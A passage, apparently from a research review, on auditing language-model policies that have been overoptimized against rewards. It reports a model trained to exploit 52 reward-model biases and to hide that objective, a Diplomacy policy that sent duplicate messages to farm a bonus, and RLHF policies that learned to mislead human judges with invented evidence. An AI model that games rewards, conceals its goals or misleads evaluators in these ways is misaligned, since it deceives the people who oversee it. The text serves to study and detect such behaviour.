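The best tools all use the model's outputs, but in response to unusual prompts. Text completion, for example, has the model continue raw text without the chat format. The agent gained nothing from this tool when it had to write the prompts itself, and did not use it at all in two-thirds of runs. It did far better when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for it.

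Internal tools helped on some of the easier targets. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger concealment training, the same tools made the agent slightly worse. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training, and on these no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

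Part of the problem was that the agent couldn't use what the tools found. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed it up. In another case, SAE features about regulation raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, but two of the output-based tools reached 15.

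These internal tools inspected one model at a time, so they could not distinguish a new feature from one Llama had always had. Introspection adapters do use the original model, and they have the best result on this test. Shenoy and colleagues report that they succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier internal tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, which would reduce the adapters' lead to one point.

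### A model trained to exploit 52 biases

One model organism comes much closer to an overoptimized policy. Researchers at Anthropic built it for an auditing game in which teams of people tried to work out its hidden objective, and three of the four teams succeeded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

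1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One is that they prefer recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate. Another is that they like whole numbers written with a decimal place.
2. The team sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them by how many of the biases they exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones, leaving out five biases.
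3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective.

After the second stage, the model exploited the five omitted biases more often as well, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. After the third stage, its outputs almost never revealed this. In the original experiment, asking the model to write the user's next message brought out relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of the assistant did so in 11.4%, but neither method worked on the replication.

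Several internal methods have since been tried on it:

| Method | Access | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 general questions | Outputs | The model admits 2 of the 52 biases |
| Introspection adapter | Weights | The model describes 16 of the 52 |
| Diff Mining | Both models' logits | Words related to at least a third of the 52 |
| SAE trained on the original Llama | Activations | One feature that is active during several different exploits |

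The adapter and Diff Mining recovered similar numbers, but the adapter's output is more informative. It describes what the model does in a sentence, while Diff Mining gives words such as "chocolate", "decimal" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), which Kocher and colleagues matched to the known list. An auditor without the list would learn that something about Kotlin had changed, but not that the model avoids variables that can be empty.

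The choice of text also affected what Diff Mining found. With multilingual text, it returned names of colours, which match a bias about Spanish answers. With mathematics problems, it returned "odds", which matches a bias about probabilities. This is a milder version of the problem that describers have with prompts.

Neither the adapter nor Diff Mining produced any output stating that the model's objective was to score well with reward models. Diff Mining's top tokens were forms of "AI", which is a clue but also fits many other explanations.

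The SAE result is the most intriguing and the hardest to use. Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's answers. One of them is active when the model adds a country's population in brackets, writes a needless decimal, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. These habits seem unrelated, so a describer would list them separately, but the feature suggests a shared cause. In the original Llama, though, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on that would have been of little use to an auditor. The team knew the biases in advance and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

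The organism is still an imperfect stand-in for an overoptimized policy. It first learned about its exploits from documents that described them, and words like "Kotlin" and "chocolate" may come from those documents. A policy that finds exploits by trial and error is not trained on such documents. In AuditBench, document-trained models were also the easiest to audit.

This model may be easier to understand from its outputs than its concealment suggests, because it hides its objective but not its habits. In one printed conversation, it writes that July has "31.0 days", which would be hard for a describer to miss. Its biases about Kotlin or Hindi would appear only with suitable prompts. None of these studies gave a describer the model's answers alongside the original Llama's, so nobody knows how many of the 52 biases it would have found without access to the internals.

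## Do the descriptions help people understand the policy?

Somebody has to read each hypothesis and decide what to do, whether it comes from a model's outputs or its weights. To be useful, a description must be true and help the reader predict what the policy will do, and a description can read well without doing either. "The trained policy negotiates with greater maturity" reads well, but two readers could look for quite different things. "The trained policy uses slightly more commas" might be true, but it would hardly help anyone recognize an output. If it is true, "The trained policy calls itself an emperor when it negotiates" gives readers a specific behavior to expect.

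Statistical checks test whether a description is true. To measure whether it helps people predict which policy produced an output, a researcher can show them one output from each policy and ask which is which, first without the description and then with it. The gain in accuracy is called *uplift*.

### A policy that learned to play Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected opinions and measured uplift for the same kinds of hypothesis. They trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate in writing and fight over territory. The policy gained a point for each supply centre (a scoring territory) it took and lost a point for each one it gave up, with a small bonus for holding more than it started with. It also earned 0.02 points for every message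 it sent during movement phases. The reward had no KL penalty.

The study compares early and late outputs from one run of 25 batches. The reward was a hand-written formula, so the study provides little evidence about the errors of a learned reward model. The policy also got better at the game, so it was not overoptimized in the usual sense.

The team ran two describers on 900 games from this run. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game, cutting it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, and then summarized each batch of summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

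The other describer used a sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features on a reader model, Gemma 3 27B, to find features that became more or less active in the policy's text as training went on. A language model labelled these features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest by the behaviour they seemed to share. A feature for royal titles means little by itself, but grouped with features for Napoleon and for empires, it suggests that the policy had begun to role-play as an emperor.

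One feature picked up duplicate messages, which exploited the message bonus. Fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a supply centre. While investigating the transcripts by hand, the researchers noticed that the policy had also started to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. The describer had missed these entries, but its finding led the researchers to them. A text search confirmed both kinds of duplication.

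The features also helped explain a second run, in which the policy never improved. Its rewards fell behind those of the successful run at step 9, but one feature already differed between the two runs at step 6. The researchers read examples and found that this feature marked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. The failing policy had not learned to use that command correctly.

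### Expert ratings against uplift

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis helped them understand the change in behaviour and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples. Separately, three language-model judges, with and without a hypothesis, compared a 250-token excerpt from the first five batches with one from the last five and judged which came later.

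| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Significantly helped the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% (3 of 14) |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% (26 of 29) |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% (9 of 20) |

The experts preferred hypotheses from the summaries, but these helped the judges least often. That contrast is weaker than it looks, since several of them raised accuracy by 20 to 27 points and missed significance apparently because the judges had few excerpts to test them on. The average uplift, reported in an appendix, was 8.3 points for hypotheses from summaries and 8.0 for SAE features.

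A bigger problem is how Yan and colleagues chose the excerpts. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p₀ of early excerpts and p₁ of late ones. A reader shown one of each picks the excerpt with the behaviour as the later one, and guesses if both or neither show it. If the excerpts are drawn at random, the reader's accuracy is ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2, the same formula as for the classifiers described earlier.

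But in the main test, when a hypothesis predicted an increase, the team picked a late excerpt that showed the behaviour and drew the early one at random. This effectively sets p₁ to 1, so accuracy is 1 − p₀/2 whatever the true late rate is.

| Early rate | Late rate | Accuracy, both excerpts random | Accuracy, late excerpt chosen to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 61.5% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 97.5% |
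| 28% | 5% | 38.5% | 86% |

A hypothesis with the direction of change backwards could therefore pass easily. The 90% figure is good evidence that judges can recognize these behaviours in a short text, but the evidence that they became more common has to come from the correlation with training step. When the team also tried drawing both excerpts at random, the average uplift was 8.3 points for summaries and 7.0 for SAE features. By the formula, these gains correspond to a change in frequency of about 15 points.

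### Thirty-two readers

The team then gave the task to 32 volunteers, who supplied 277 answers covering 18 hypotheses. Each person judged up to five pairs of excerpts unaided and then the same pairs with a hypothesis. Unaided accuracy was about 48%, no better than guessing. These are ten of the 18 results:

| Hypothesis about later training | Source | Accuracy | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
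| More talk of "my territory" and "your domain" | SAE | 100% | +52 |
| More focus on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| More imperial role-play | SAE | 83% | +35 |
| More ultimatums | SAE | 80% | +32 |
| More aggressive diplomacy | Summaries | 33% | −15 |
| More deceptive diplomacy | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Fewer tool and environment errors | SAE | 25% | −23 |
| More diplomacy in foreign languages | SAE | 20% | −28 |
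| Fewer early eliminations | Summaries | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. Each hypothesis's accuracy is based on only about eight answers. If everyone had guessed, about five of the 18 hypotheses would still have had accuracies of 25% or below or 75% or above. Eleven did, so the spread is probably more than luck, but the result for any single hypothesis is weak evidence. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs of excerpts, so one misleading pair could distort a fifth of its answers.

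Yan and colleagues suggest that short excerpts put the summary hypotheses at a disadvantage because they describe behaviour that unfolds over a long game. Their explanation fits the deception hypothesis, which involved offering peace just before attacking. A 250-token excerpt will rarely contain both the offer and the attack.

Short excerpts can't be the whole explanation. A reader who finds nothing relevant should guess and be right about half the time, but accuracy on several hypotheses was far below that. Something led people to the wrong excerpt, possibly the direction of the claim. Three of the 18 hypotheses predicted that a behaviour would become rarer, and their accuracies were 0%, 20% and 25%. For these, the earlier excerpt is the one that shows the behaviour, so a reader who simply picked the excerpt that matched the description would be wrong nearly every time. The study did not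 test this explanation, but rewording "fewer errors" as "more orders accepted at the first attempt" would be an easy way to check it.

The wording of a hypothesis may also affect accuracy. The hypothesis about aggressive diplomacy, which lists ultimatums among its signs, led to 33% accuracy, while the one that mentions only ultimatums led to 80%. The excerpts also differed, so this comparison is rough. A fairer test would use the same games for both kinds of hypothesis and vary the length of the excerpts. If short excerpts cause the gap, it should close as they get longer.

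The descriptions may be more useful to a model than to a person. When the team added ten hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 playing France, its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, but if the reported spreads are standard deviations, the p-value for ten games per condition would be about 0.05. The instructions also included 30 sample passages, which might have raised the score even without the descriptions.

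### People favour views that make them less accurate

Reif, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond One Output*, 2026) interviewed 13 researchers about how they judge sets of model outputs. Most read a handful, often five to ten, in a notebook or text file, which one called an "impression test". Another complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from the other. The interviewees wanted to know what a typical output looks like, how much outputs vary, where they diverge and what the rare outliers are, but they found reading everything overwhelming.

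The team built a tool that merges many outputs into one graph, with shared phrases drawn as common paths. They compared it with a plain scrolling list in three experiments, using short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game. In the experiment closest to comparing policies, 40 people looked at 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. They were 10 percentage points more accurate with the list. People also did about 6 points better with the list when they studied a single set. They did better with the graph, by 12 points, only when they had to say which of two sets was more varied.

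Yet in all three experiments, participants said the graph gave them a better understanding of the range of outputs. This evidence concerns graphs and prompts rather than written descriptions and policies, but the pattern resembles the Diplomacy results, where expert approval was a poor guide to uplift. The similarity is a reason to measure what readers can do with a description instead of asking whether they like it. The results also suggest keeping the outputs next to the summary. About 80% of participants liked the idea of a combined view, although Reif and colleagues did not test whether it improved their accuracy.

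### Sentences that claim more than the evidence

Most hypotheses are *generics*, statements about a whole category with no "some", "most" or percentage. For example, "The trained policy flatters users" describes a real change if flattery has risen from 5% to 28% of outputs, but a reader may think the policy usually flatters users.

People differ in how broadly they interpret such sentences. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people and two language models rate conclusions from psychology and medicine on a five-point scale, from applying only to the people studied to applying to everyone. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points broader than laypeople did. When asked how best to word a moderate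 finding, 6% of people chose a bare generic and 64% chose "this study suggests", while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. A describer might likewise prefer the broad wording, and an expert who approves it might not realize that other readers may interpret it more broadly.

Language models also tend to drop numbers when they summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries from ten models. For full articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a broad generalization were nearly five times those for an expert's summary of the same article. In the subset of models they examined for types of error, the most common was replacing a quantified claim with a generic one. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of overgeneralizing, while removing most of the randomness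 from sampling cut them by 76%. All ten models are now old, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem is not inevitable. But a describer that summarizes games, then batches, then the whole run could lose a number at any of the three stages.

Readers may not notice what a plain-language description loses, because it is pleasant to read. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found a model's simplified version easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgments, though replacing technical terms sometimes made it less precise. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people rated hasty generalizations as more logical than several other fallacies, such as slippery-slope arguments. Making a claim about the whole policy from three striking outputs is a hasty generalization.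 Neither study involved descriptions of a policy, so they only suggest that readers might miss these problems.

### Reading the outputs is no safe standard either

A developer who distrusts descriptions could read the outputs instead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge a model's outputs before and after reward training. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

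| Task and reward | Change in approval | Readers' error rate, base policy | Readers' error rate, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, preferences for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the policies more correct, but people approved of them more. After training with the reward built for the story task, the policy got readers to accept 65.1% of its wrong answers, compared with 41.0% of the base policy's wrong answers on the same questions. The trained policies had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write programs that passed the kinds of tests people tried.

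The claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour has since lost much of its support. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward model was not given the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. With full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

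The cuts may not be the only cause. When Chandna and colleagues put them back in the new setup, accuracy dropped close to chance again, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part, and they doubt that cut-off text explains most of the programming result. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the audit, includes a reply from the original team, which argues that withholding the story was realistic because people with little time can't check long texts either.

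People did accept more of the policies' convincing wrong answers, and the dispute is only about why the policies wrote them. Someone skimming an overoptimized policy's outputs has even less time per output than those people had, and usually no answer key. They can confirm by reading that an answer is longer or more flattering, but they need a reference to check claims about accuracy.

### What a trustworthy report shows

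These failures suggest what should accompany each hypothesis. The table gives an example, using invented results on 500 held-out prompts for a policy that training has made more likely to praise its users.

| Part of the report | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in each policy | Praise in 140 of 500 trained outputs and 25 of 500 base outputs | Reading "praises users more" as "usually praises users" |
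| Typical examples | Five outputs drawn at random from the 140 | Judging the change by its most striking case |
| Contrary examples | Base outputs with praise, and trained outputs that criticize the user | Thinking the habit is new or universal |
| Conditions | When users share their own work, 80 of 100 trained outputs and 15 of 100 base outputs; otherwise, 60 of 400 and 10 of 400 | Expecting the same rate on every prompt |
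| What was not tested | Long conversations, languages other than English, whether the praise was deserved | Taking silence as a sign that nothing changed |

The random draw matters because describers often illustrate a hypothesis with the outputs that fit it best. Those examples teach a reader to recognize the behaviour, but they make it look stronger and more frequent than it is. Contrary examples correct this and show how the judge distinguished praise from ordinary politeness.

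A developer could check whether such a report works by testing readers on new outputs drawn at random from both policies. Even a perfect reader would do only slightly better than guessing on each pair. If the best possible accuracy is 61.5%, as in the first row of the excerpt table, the developer would need about 150 answers on different pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a perfect reader from one who is guessing. The Diplomacy study had only about eight answers per hypothesis.

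Asking readers for a forecast would be more informative. The developer could describe a new set of 100 prompts in which users share their own poems, and ask how many of the trained policy's answers will contain praise. Readers of the full entry should say about 80, while those who have read only "the trained policy praises users more" can't tell whether to say 10 or 80. The developer can then compare the forecasts with the policy's real answers.
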